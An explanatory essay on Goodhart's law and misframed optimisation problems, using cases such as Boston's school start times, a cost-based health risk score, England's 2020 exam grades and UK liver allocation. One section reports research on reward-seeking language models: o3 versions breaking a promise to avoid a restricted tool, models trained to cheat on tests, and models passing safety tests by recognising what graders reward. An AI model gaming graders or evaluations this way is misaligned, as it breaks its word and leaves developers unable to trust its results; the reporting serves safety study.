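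Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote that Goodhart wrote for a conference in Australia in 1975. The law is that a pattern in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006, *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*). The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities.

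The home-care service would run into Goodhart's law if it paid carers by the visit. Some might split an hour with a client into two half-hour visits on the same day, which would double the count without giving the client any more care. Requiring a minimum number of rural visits would not prevent this, because carers could split those too.

Even when nobody changes their behaviour, a proxy can fail at the extremes because it contains errors. In ordinary weeks, a high count of visits usually reflects hard work, but the highest count among thousands of weeks may be a typing mistake. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the effect of pushing a proxy higher depends on how common very large errors are compared with very good results. As large errors become more common, pushing the proxy higher becomes useless and then harmful.

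### The error of the third kind

Kimball's error of the third kind, a right answer to the wrong problem, can occur without an optimiser or any pressure on a measure. In another of his examples, an engineer brings a statistician a list of particle sizes, explains that his method can't detect the smallest particles, and asks how to estimate the average and the spread. The busy statistician hands him a paper on samples with one end missing, which answers that question soundly.

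But the list was not a sample. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured the percentage larger than each of several sizes. The timing of his measurements fixed the sizes, and the percentages were the data. The statistician realised this only when the engineer came back with a result that fell far outside a table in the paper. Kimball adds that there must be many more errors of this kind, because people hear only about the ones that somebody corrects.

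Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, redefined the error as a probability, namely how likely it is that someone has worked out an answer to a problem other than the one that needed solving. That probability is hard to estimate from experience if most of the errors stay hidden. Extreme answers are the easiest to catch. The home-care manager would immediately notice a plan with no rural visits, but she might approve one with 86 urban and 7 rural visits, although the same fault could have produced it.

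### The same fault in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning

Language model developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want.

Such training may produce a reward-seeking model, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as one whose behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. In one test, the researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

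Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict between the two by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the supposed wishes of the graders or of the leadership have more influence.

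In a coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that graders reward finishing | Taught that graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
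| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed graders reward. In 14 coding tests about style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, though more in some tests than in others. The relative influence of users and developers changed much less.

These versions of o3 came from a capabilities training run, before any safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have affected honesty directly, since both copies of the early version broke their promises less often than the same model had before training on any documents. So much text about honesty may have made honesty more prominent. The gap between the copies is therefore better evidence than either percentage alone.

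The method did pass a check on models with a known fault. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for a higher score. On a question of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Redwood had also trained a version of Kimi K2.5 to cheat. That model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that the training had less effect on it.

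This fault is harder to correct than the home-care manager's. She can read her optimiser's objective, change it and get a different plan the same day, but developers cannot simply read what a trained model has learned to pursue. If they correct the grader, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader now rewards something else. It may also do well in safety tests because it recognises what they reward, so Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

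### Telling a misframed problem from an unwelcome result

If the manager sets aside hours for the countryside, a client in town who loses a visit might say that the manager has misframed the new problem too. If anyone who dislikes a result can make this charge and nothing can disprove it, it is only a complaint. Mitchell and colleagues note that people often have conflicting goals, which more data will not resolve. Mitroff and Silvers, in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, accept that nobody can be sure they have chosen the wrong problem, though they think there are clear warning signs.

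The charge that a model solved the wrong problem can be tested if the critic has to make claims that could turn out to be false. The critic should first name what is missing and where it belongs. "The plan is unfair" is too vague to check, but anyone can read the objective and see whether it gives credit for reaching rural clients.

The critic also needs evidence, preferably from before the plan was made, that the people responsible consider what it omits essential. The service might have a contract to cover the whole county, or have sent carers to the villages for years. Sometimes people recognise a requirement only when they see a plan that breaks it. In that case, they can say whether they would object to the same omission in a plan that suited them.

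If a model recommends a bad plan because it leaves something out, adding the missing item should change the plan. Suppose a carer complains that the plan ignores clients who live alone. The manager adds a requirement for at least 30 visits to such clients, and the optimiser returns the same plan because that plan already included 35. The model did lack a requirement for these clients, but the omission did not cause whatever the carer disliked that week.

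The people responsible must also prefer the new answer once they know what they would give up for it. Requiring 20 rural visits reduces the total from 100 to 80. If the manager sees the lower total and returns to the all-urban plan, she would have liked rural care but did not consider it essential.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test for reward hacking, one kind of failure. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under some ordinary way of working, and optimising the proxy must produce a worse result on the true goal than that ordinary way did. Suppose the manager accepts the square-root score as her true goal, and her staff used to make 50 urban and 25 rural visits, which scores 12.1. The all-urban plan scores 10, so it counts as reward hacking if the number of visits had correlated with the score until then. If poor scheduling had previously limited the staff to 40 urban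 and 5 rural visits, the old score would have been 8.6. The all-urban plan would then be an improvement, not reward hacking, even though the problem was still misframed.

The client in town would probably fail the earlier tests. The manager's problem already counts urban visits, so the client objects only to how much weight they get compared with rural ones. He may have a good case, but this is a disagreement about goals, and whoever has the authority to set the service's priorities has to decide it.

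The tests also depend on who counts as responsible. If the service's board had openly decided to serve only the town, the all-urban plan would give the board what it wanted. Rural clients could still object, but their objection would be to the board's decision, and they would have to take it to whoever funds or regulates the service.

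## What happened when optimised decisions proved unacceptable?

In December 2017, families in Boston learned that most of the city's schools would start at new times, which the district had chosen with the help of an optimiser. They protested, and the district withdrew the plan about two weeks later. People have also objected to an American health-care algorithm, to England's exam grades in 2020 and to the British system for offering donated livers. In all four cases, the software worked roughly as its designers had specified.

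### Boston's buses and school start times

In 2016, Boston Public Schools spent $120 million, more than a tenth of its budget, to carry nearly 30,000 pupils on 650 buses, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. The next year the district held a contest for a better way to plan the routes, and a team from MIT won.

Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* describes the winning model. It assigns pupils to stops and orders the stops so that nobody rides for more than an hour. It then links routes across schools, so that a bus can finish a run for one school and start a run for another. In 30 minutes it produced a plan 20% more efficient than the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million. In the third year, the district still ran the model each summer and let staff adjust the routes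 by hand during the year.

A bus can make more runs if schools start at different times, so the team built a second model to choose the start times. The district wanted fair start times that reduced the cost of buses. It also wanted more high schools to start after 8:00, because teenagers naturally fall asleep late, and fewer young children to leave school after 4:00, when it may be getting dark. It also prioritised pupils with special needs. Goodman reports that administrators had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but ranked it below these goals.

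The model did well on the goals it had. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project, gives the main results, and WGBH (2017) reported the district's figures on race:

| Group of pupils | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school pupils starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
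| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |

The plan would have saved another $12 million a year, but it would have changed the start times of 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15, and CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* reported that some would have moved by about two hours.

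Parents objected that they would have to rearrange their work and pay for more afternoon childcare. In Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*, a campaigner for later high school starts sums up the families' view: "You're reducing the bus budget by making me pay for daycare." The local branch of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and two other groups welcomed the later high school times. But in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they said that no research supported a 7:15 start for the youngest children and that the changes would harm families of colour most.

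The table helps to explain why groups that the plan was meant to help opposed it. The plan would have closed the racial gap in early starts by giving every group more of them. Black children in elementary school would have become as likely as white children to start before 8:00, but considerably more likely than they already were.

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan. He wrote in a letter that the new times "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The letter appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The teachers' union welcomed the decision, but pointed out that it was bad news for schools that would still finish after 4:10.

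#### Could the district have overridden the worst cases?

The Henderson School in Dorchester looked like a good candidate for an override. The plan moved its start from 8:30 to 7:15. Lucy Karp, a three-year-old pupil, had a nurse and needed help with an afternoon feeding, and her family took almost two hours to leave the house, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, WBUR (2017) reported, so district staff had a strong reason to restore the school's 8:30 start.

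Changing one school's start time is easy on its own, but schools share buses. If a bus serves one school at 7:15 and another at 8:30, moving the first school to 8:30 requires a second bus. The routing project had saved about $100,000 for each bus it removed, so at that rate ten extra buses would cost about $1 million a year.

According to WBUR (2017), 105 of 125 schools were to get new start times. Granting enough exceptions to satisfy most families would have used up the savings and given the best times to the schools with the loudest parents, so the start-time problem had to be reframed. Overrides did work for the bus routes, because moving a stop usually affects only the pupils on that route.

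#### Was the plan wrong, or badly introduced?

Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, has held both views. In December 2017 he co-signed a newspaper article that blamed Boston's political process for what it had told the algorithm to optimise. The MIT researchers then asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although only about 15% of families in the school system are white. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito concludes that the plan was better for most people, and that families who gained from it probably paid less attention than those who lost. Goodman also thinks the district introduced the plan badly because it gave the public almost no chance to see the trade-offs or adjust the model.

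The other view is that the model left out something families valued. The district had surveyed families about their preferences, and its presentation *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) reports responses covering about 7,500 pupils. Starts between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but there was no consensus. At one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. According to Education Next, elementary parents generally wanted later starts and high school parents wanted 8:00 or earlier, but the plan gave each group the opposite.

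Another weakness of the survey question was that it asked parents to rate each start time from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like", but not how a change from their current time would affect them. A mother might not mind a 7:30 start in principle, yet lose her job if her son's school moved from 9:30 to 7:30, and the district could not have learned this from her rating.

The same researchers later helped San Francisco change the start times of all 133 of its schools. In an article from UVA Darden, Arthur Delarue, a member of the team, says they looked for schedules that were "good enough" and let officials explore them in a spreadsheet. The district chose three start times and saves nearly $5.5 million a year. A year later, a survey suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. This gives some support to the view that Boston's main fault was the process, but San Francisco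 also had a new state law to obey, and it made the change while its schools were teaching online, when families had fewer routines to disrupt.

Boston has since moved towards a staggered schedule. In 2025 the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* said that almost all schools now start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Mayor Michelle Wu, who announced it, had been among the critics in 2017, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Boston could evidently accept early starts for some schools.

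Both views are partly right, but the first explains less. A better explanation might have won over people who doubted the benefits, but it would not have helped a parent who could not afford another two hours of childcare. The district knew that change had drawbacks and chose to give them little priority. In his letter, Chang effectively admitted that this was a mistake, although he wrote it under heavy political pressure.

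### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, much as CCNC did in North Carolina. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for extra care automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

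The algorithm did not use race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so it was fair and accurate as a predictor of cost. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients find it harder to get care, so a model that predicts spending ranks them too low.

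The researchers estimated the effect in two ways. They first imagined replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target:

| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% |
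|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The second comparison is the better guide to what reframing can achieve, because a hospital could use such a model. The gain came from the choice of target, since the patients and the kind of data were the same.

Nobody at the hospital had protested. The patients who missed out had no reason to know that a score existed, and researchers found the fault only because they had access to both the scores and the medical records. They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

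Doctors at the hospital could override the score, but this helped little. About 19% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the share would have been about 18% if the doctors had followed the scores, and about 27% under a model that predicted illness. Like the nurse in North Carolina, each doctor could correct the ranking only for patients she knew.

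*Racial bias in a medical algorithm favors white patients over sicker black patients* (Washington Post, 2019) identified the algorithm's maker as Optum. The company called the conclusions misleading and said that the cost score was only one of the things its customers should consider. That defence has some force, but the doctors did have other information, and it made a difference of only about one percentage point.

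The right target is also unsettled. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are more common among people with poor access to care. It also doesn't show who would benefit from extra care, and the same problem led CCNC to abandon risk as a target. A very sick patient may already be getting everything a care manager could arrange.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The government told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, compared with about 25% in 2019.

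Ofqual therefore used a model, which it describes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications in summer 2020*. For each subject at each school, the model started from the grades the school's pupils had achieved in the previous three years. It adjusted these grades if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than those previous pupils. It then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. The teachers' own grades had no effect in large classes.

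The model met its national aim. When results came out on 13 August, just under 28% of entries had an A or A*. But 39% of grades, about 280,000, were lower than the teachers had proposed, and many pupils lost university places.

A model can get the total number of fails right while giving individual pupils the wrong grades. Suppose a class has 20 pupils, one pupil in 20 usually fails, and the model fails the lowest-ranked pupil. If all 20 had the same 5% chance of failing, that pupil's grade would be wrong 95% of the time. The most accurate prediction for each pupil is a pass, but 20 passes would not match the school's record, so keeping the distribution makes the individual predictions worse. This case is extreme, because a good ranking does contain information, but nobody can rank pupils well enough to know who would have had a bad day.

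Pupils objected that their grades depended on how older pupils at their school had done. A brilliant pupil at a school with no recent A* had little chance of getting one. The model also favoured small classes. For classes of five or fewer, it used the teachers' grades, which were generous, and for classes of up to about 15 it gave those grades some weight, because a few past results are a poor guide to future ones. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

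The government tried to deal with the complaints through appeals. Schools could already appeal if the wrong data had been used or if past results were a poor guide to this year's pupils. Just before results day, the education secretary promised that pupils could also appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August it gave every pupil the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

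Appeals are overrides, and they could have corrected the grade of the brilliant pupil at the weak school, but not 280,000 lowered grades in the weeks before university terms began. They also worked against the model's main aim, since each successful appeal added a high grade without lowering another pupil's. Enough successful appeals would eventually have restored the teachers' grades, starting with pupils whose schools were good at appealing.

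People still disagree about whether the final result was fairer. It no longer tied pupils' grades to older pupils' results, but it favoured pupils with optimistic teachers over those with strict ones. When teachers set the grades again in 2021, about 44% of A-level entries received an A or A*. The regulator then spent two years bringing grades back to roughly their old level. Its worry about grade inflation was reasonable, even though the remedy harmed individual pupils.

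### Who is offered a liver

Until 2018, a British transplant centre that received a donated liver usually chose which of its own patients should have it. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, then introduced a national scheme for many of these livers. A computer uses facts about the patient and the donor to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score for each adult with chronic liver disease on the waiting list. The scheme offers the liver to any extremely urgent patients first, then to the patient with the highest score.

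The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with this liver than without one, but it looks only five years ahead:

score = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it, both over the next five years

In an invented example of the limit's effect, two patients need a transplant, and the younger one is strong enough to survive longer without it.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
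|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 57 months | 52 months |
| Next five years, without transplant | 45 months | 30 months |
| Gain that the score counts | 12 months | 22 months |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 years | 10 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain three times as many years. The calculation counts at most 60 months of life with a transplant, so it leaves out almost all of the extra life a young person would gain.

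In 2023, the Financial Times publicised complaints from younger patients and some of their doctors. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the score with data from patients in Edinburgh and found that it favoured older patients over younger patients whose livers were in a similar state. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, traced much of the problem to the five-year limit, which can look like a technical detail.

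The scheme also worked as intended. Attia and colleagues report that after it was introduced, fewer people died in the short term while waiting, and death rates became more equal across age groups. More livers had gone to older patients who were more likely to die soon, and fewer to younger ones. Unlike the Boston plan and the English grades, the scheme stayed in use despite the criticism, and in 2024 it still ranked patients by the five-year score.

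Doctors have little room to correct the ranking. A surgeon can refuse a liver offered to her patient, for example because it is a poor match, but it then goes to the next patient on the list, and she can't redirect it to a young patient of her own. When the scheme began, centres still chose the recipients of some livers, mostly from donors whose hearts had stopped, and could use these to help patients the score disadvantaged. But without an agreed view of how much age should matter, each centre would decide for itself, which was a drawback of the system before 2018.

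Counting survival over a longer period would help younger patients, but any period favours some patients over others. If the score counted a whole lifetime, a patient of 62 would usually rank below a patient of 30 and might die waiting. Some people think a liver should go to whoever will die soonest without it, others that it should go where it will add the most years of life, and others that the young have a special claim because they have lived fewer years. Five-year survival is a compromise between the first two views and gives the third no weight.

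### What the four framings left out

| Case | What the problem left out | What overrides could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | The cost to families of changing their routines | Rescued a few schools, at the price of extra buses |
| Health-care score | Illness that does not lead to spending | Helped patients whom a doctor happened to know |
| Exam grades | Each pupil's claim to a grade for their own work | Corrected the clearest cases, but too slowly for the rest |
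| Liver offers | Years of life after the fifth | Helped one patient by passing over another |

The omissions had different causes. Boston's officials had discussed the disruption that change would cause and ranked it low. Ofqual was following an instruction to hold grades steady. The health-care company used spending because it was easy to measure and seemed a close enough proxy for health needs. A list of forgotten values would therefore have helped with the health-care score but not in Boston, where officials had already considered the value and needed to give it more weight.

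Better predictions would have changed little in three of the cases. Even with exact bus costs, the plan would still have changed most schools' start times. A perfect forecast of spending would still have ranked Black patients too low, because less is spent on their care. A doctor who knew exactly how long each patient would live over the next five years would still have offered the liver to the 62-year-old.

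The exam grades are the exception. If Ofqual had known what each pupil would have scored, most of the complaints would have disappeared and the national distribution would have needed no adjustment. But the government had cancelled the exams that would have shown this. With only rankings and past results, Ofqual had to choose between grades that were too high overall and grades that were wrong for many individuals. A better algorithm could have made that choice only slightly easier.

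## How can someone tell that the problem is framed wrongly, and what should they do?

In three of the four public disputes, better predictions would have changed little. Anyone who dislikes a recommendation can apply the same test by asking whether they would still object if the model's predictions were perfect. If they would, the problem is framed wrongly. Otherwise, the fault is usually in the data or the model, and a correction or an override may be enough.

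A model works "perfectly" if it does the job people gave it without error. A perfect predictive model always forecasts its target correctly. A perfect optimiser has exact data and finds the plan that scores best on its objective.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which workers on the Allegheny County hotline thought a family's score was high mainly because it included the father's records. He was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the score. A perfect forecast would already account for his absence, which would resolve the workers' objection. A quick way to check such a suspicion is to run the score with and without one relative, as hotline staff sometimes did, to see how much that person's records matter.

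A supervisor on the same hotline complained about high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school. Suppose the forecast for one of them is correct, and the county will remove him from home within two years. The supervisor could still object that missing school puts a 15-year-old in no danger today, and that she has to judge today's danger. Her objection is to what the score predicts, so it would apply to the next case too.

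*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a less simple case, a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in turn. When the only objective was to reduce the cost of holding stock, the optimiser planned much lower stocks than Dow's planners did. A planner could object that a large unexpected order would empty the tanks. Perfect demand forecasts would remove this objection, but no company will ever have them. The problem is therefore framed wrongly if it leaves out the cost of running short when demand is uncertain. England's exam regulator faced a similar difficulty in 2020.

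People often have more than one complaint about a recommendation, and they should test each one separately. Passing the test doesn't show that an objection is justified, because the complaint from the client in town who wants more visits would also pass.

### When staff and the model have different aims

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Most said the score played a fairly small part in their decisions. They were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events over the next two years. One worker said the score had "very little to do with immediate safety". Another pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts.

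In 2018 a deputy director of the county department described the workers' focus on the current allegation as partly a matter of trust in the computer. The perfect-model test shows that more trust would not be enough, because a worker who believed every score would still have to decide whether a child was in immediate danger.

The workers' objection does not prove that the county chose the wrong target. The designers picked a two-year period to balance the workers' attention to immediate danger. Some workers welcomed this in principle but did not know how to combine a long-term risk with what they had just heard on the telephone. The county could keep the target but change how it uses the prediction, for example by investigating when a child seems to be in danger now and offering voluntary help when only the long-term risk is high. US bank regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised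 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that an accurate model that works as designed can still be very risky if people misapply it.

Thirteen people at one agency are a small sample, and people do not always know what influences them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation, then, as they watched, changed one after seeing a high score. Such interviews work well for finding out what staff think is missing, but they are a poor measure of how much a score affects decisions. They also leave out the families, who may want something different from what the workers or the county want.

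### Reading a record of overrides

A single objection may reflect one unusual case, so a record of many overrides is better evidence, provided that people write down their reasons. If the reasons vary, such as an eviction in one case and a broken leg in another, the model may have no general fault, and staff can keep handling exceptions as they arise. If the same reason keeps coming up, the model may lack a useful factor, or the problem as framed may leave out a goal.

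Hotline workers often overrode high scores that they blamed on repeated reports about the same family. Some of these reports came from parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other. The tool counted reports without accounting for the motives behind them, so motive seems to be a missing factor. Workers had also wanted the score to reflect what the caller alleged, and in 2018 the county added broad categories of allegation to the model.

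The US Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, once advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track the results. They wrote in SR 11-7, also issued as OCC 2011-12 (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011), that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved performance, was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve document on misapplied models. It does not mention overrides or explain why the passage was dropped, but it still encourages banks to use feedback from staff and keep track of exceptions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that withdrew the old text, says regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets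 and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The old advice on overrides is still sensible, but a bank that wants to follow it now has to write it into its own policy.

The old advice also had a gap. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 120 loans and its officers approve them anyway. A year later, the bank sorts the loans by the reason the officers gave:

| Officers' reason | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults |
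|---|---|---|---|
| Many different facts, such as a legacy about to arrive | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| A signed contract for a new job | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| The applicant runs the only shop in a village | 40 | 8 | 8 |

The first group is too small and too mixed to show much. In the second, the officers had information about job contracts that the model lacked, so developers should try adding it. In the third, the model estimated the risk correctly, but the officers accepted that risk because they wanted the villages to keep their shops, a benefit the model does not include.

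If the bank judges overrides only by whether they improve the predictions, it will find the missing factor but not the missing goal, and the 40 loans to village shops will look like mistakes. The bank's directors can learn from the written reasons what the officers were trying to do, and then decide whether they share that aim.

Many people can give the same reason and all be mistaken, as with the double counting among federal probation officers. The bank should therefore compare predictions with results, as in the table, before it adds a factor.

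Few overrides may only mean that staff have stopped objecting. The Allegheny supervisors had to write down their reasons for closing any case that scored 18 or more. They found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Any replies they got tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers gave up. Some also followed high scores against their own judgement because they thought managers were watching the override rate. A manager should ask staff why they are overriding less before concluding that the model has improved.

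### Working backwards from a plan that someone prefers

People often know which plan they want before they can state the goal behind it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in *Inverse Optimization* that an analyst can work backwards from a decision to find an objective, or constraints, that would make it the best one.

Suppose the home-care manager, who has 100 staff hours a week, rejects the all-urban plan and says she would prefer 60 urban visits and 20 rural ones. An analyst assumes that she values each extra visit of one kind less than the one before, and tries this objective:

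log *u* + *w* log *r*

Here *u* and *r* are the numbers of urban and rural visits, and *w* is the unknown weight on rural visits compared with urban ones. Adding a visit to *n* others raises the natural logarithm by about 1/*n*. One more rural visit would therefore add about *w*/20. It would also take the time of two urban visits, each worth about 1/60. At the best plan the gain and the loss are equal:

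*w* / 20 = 2 / 60, so *w* = 2/3

The manager gives 40 hours of staff time to rural visits and 60 to urban ones, as if she were maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two numbers of visits. Maximising such a sum divides staff time in proportion to the weights, so the weight on rural visits is two-thirds of the weight on urban ones.

It would be a mistake to tell her that she values rural clients less, because this one choice is also consistent with other goals. If the analyst had used square roots, the same plan would have implied a weight of about 1.15 for rural visits, more than for urban visits. The plan is also best if she wants as many visits as possible with at least 20 in the countryside.

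A second choice under different conditions can help, such as the bridge closure that makes each rural visit take four hours:

| Possible goal | Best plan when a rural visit takes 2 hours | Best plan when it takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most visits, with at least 20 rural | 60 urban, 20 rural | 20 urban, 20 rural |
| Logarithms, rural weight 2/3 | 60 urban, 20 rural | 60 urban, 10 rural |
| Square roots, rural weight 1.15 | 60 urban, 20 rural | 76 urban, 6 rural |

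The analyst can show the manager the three plans in the last column and ask which she would choose. Her answer would rule out at least two of these goals, although other formulas might still fit both choices.

Chan and colleagues explain that classical methods deal with this ambiguity by considering every objective that would make the decision best and picking the one closest to an initial guess, so the guess partly determines the answer. Newer methods use many decisions and allow for some being imperfect, but even with plenty of data, analysts need extra assumptions to be sure of recovering the true goal. Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, add that the task is especially hard when several equally important aims conflict, as they do in many public services.

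Dixit and colleagues used the method on real decisions at the Dow plant. They asked a planner what mattered and drew up seven possible aims, such as avoiding low stocks and keeping production cycles to a regular length. They then split 70 past production plans at random, estimated the weight of each aim from 50 of them and tested the results on the other 20. They did this for five random splits.

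The cost of holding stock was the only one of the seven that the company could easily price, and its estimated weight was zero. An expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate it. They keep stocks within target ranges and prefer too much to too little. An analyst starting from the available cost figures would have built the whole objective around a quantity that planners did not use directly.

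The researchers turned their results into 11 claims about how the planners decide. The expert confirmed nine and rejected two. One of the rejected claims was that planners carefully balance avoiding gaps in production against keeping stocks within range, when in fact they hardly ever stop the plant on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for outside reasons, and the method treated them as deliberate choices.

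Nine out of eleven is encouraging, but only one planner judged the claims, and some claims repeated aims that a planner had named at the start. The method can also weigh only the aims on its list, and it infers them from what people have done, including any bad habits. If the home-care staff had neglected the villages for years, an objective inferred from their old schedules would carry over that neglect. An inferred goal is best used as a draft for people to correct.

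### A procedure for reframing

Once the people responsible agree that the framing may be wrong, they have to find a better one. Operational researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations decide, had this difficulty when clients disagreed about what the problem was. From the 1960s onwards they developed problem-structuring methods, which help a group compare views of a situation before anyone builds a model. In Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, for example, people describe an activity from several points of view. Each description covers what the activity is meant to achieve, who benefits or suffers, who carries it out and who could stop it.

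The home-care service could begin by writing down its purpose without mentioning anything it measures. "Help people across the county to live safely at home" is vaguer than "Make as many visits as possible", but it lets staff ask whether the number of visits serves that purpose. The Federal Reserve's new guidance also recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose.

A written statement of purpose is useful later, when people have started to think of the proxy as the goal. At the car-finance company that Passi and Barocas followed, the project stopped because nobody could accurately predict whether a person's credit score was above 500. A business analyst then attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one poor credit record from another. With a written purpose, the team would still have lacked the data it needed, but would have remembered that predicting credit scores was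 only one way to find dealers better customers.

Next, the group should list who gains and who loses under each version of the problem. Passi and Barocas compare two versions at the car-finance company. The company could predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person. This would give almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would copy any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Or the company could pass on only people with scores above 500. The rest might never reach a dealer, but dealers might consider some customers unlike those they had financed before. Which version is fairer depends on whether giving each person a chance matters more than reducing the dealers' existing bias. The staff did not discuss this explicitly and chose largely on the basis of cost and the available data.

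The list should include people who do not appear in the model. Passi and Barocas describe how some American universities use financial aid to attract students who can pay. A university can replace one $20,000 scholarship for a needy student with four smaller ones for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect an extra $240,000 over four years. Perfect predictions of who would accept the offers would only make this more profitable. The student who lost the scholarship matters to the result only if someone changes the question, for example by asking how the university can admit the most diverse class that will reach a given graduation rate.

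The group can then vary the objective and the constraints to see how each change affects the outcome. The home-care manager may decide that making 20 rural visits justifies the drop in total visits, but that making 40 does not. She should also question what everyone has taken as fixed. If carers who live near the rural clients could supply 40 of the 100 hours and make each rural visit in one hour, the service could make 60 urban visits and 40 rural ones. That would match the all-urban plan's total of 100 and remove much of the conflict between making rural visits and maximizing total visits.

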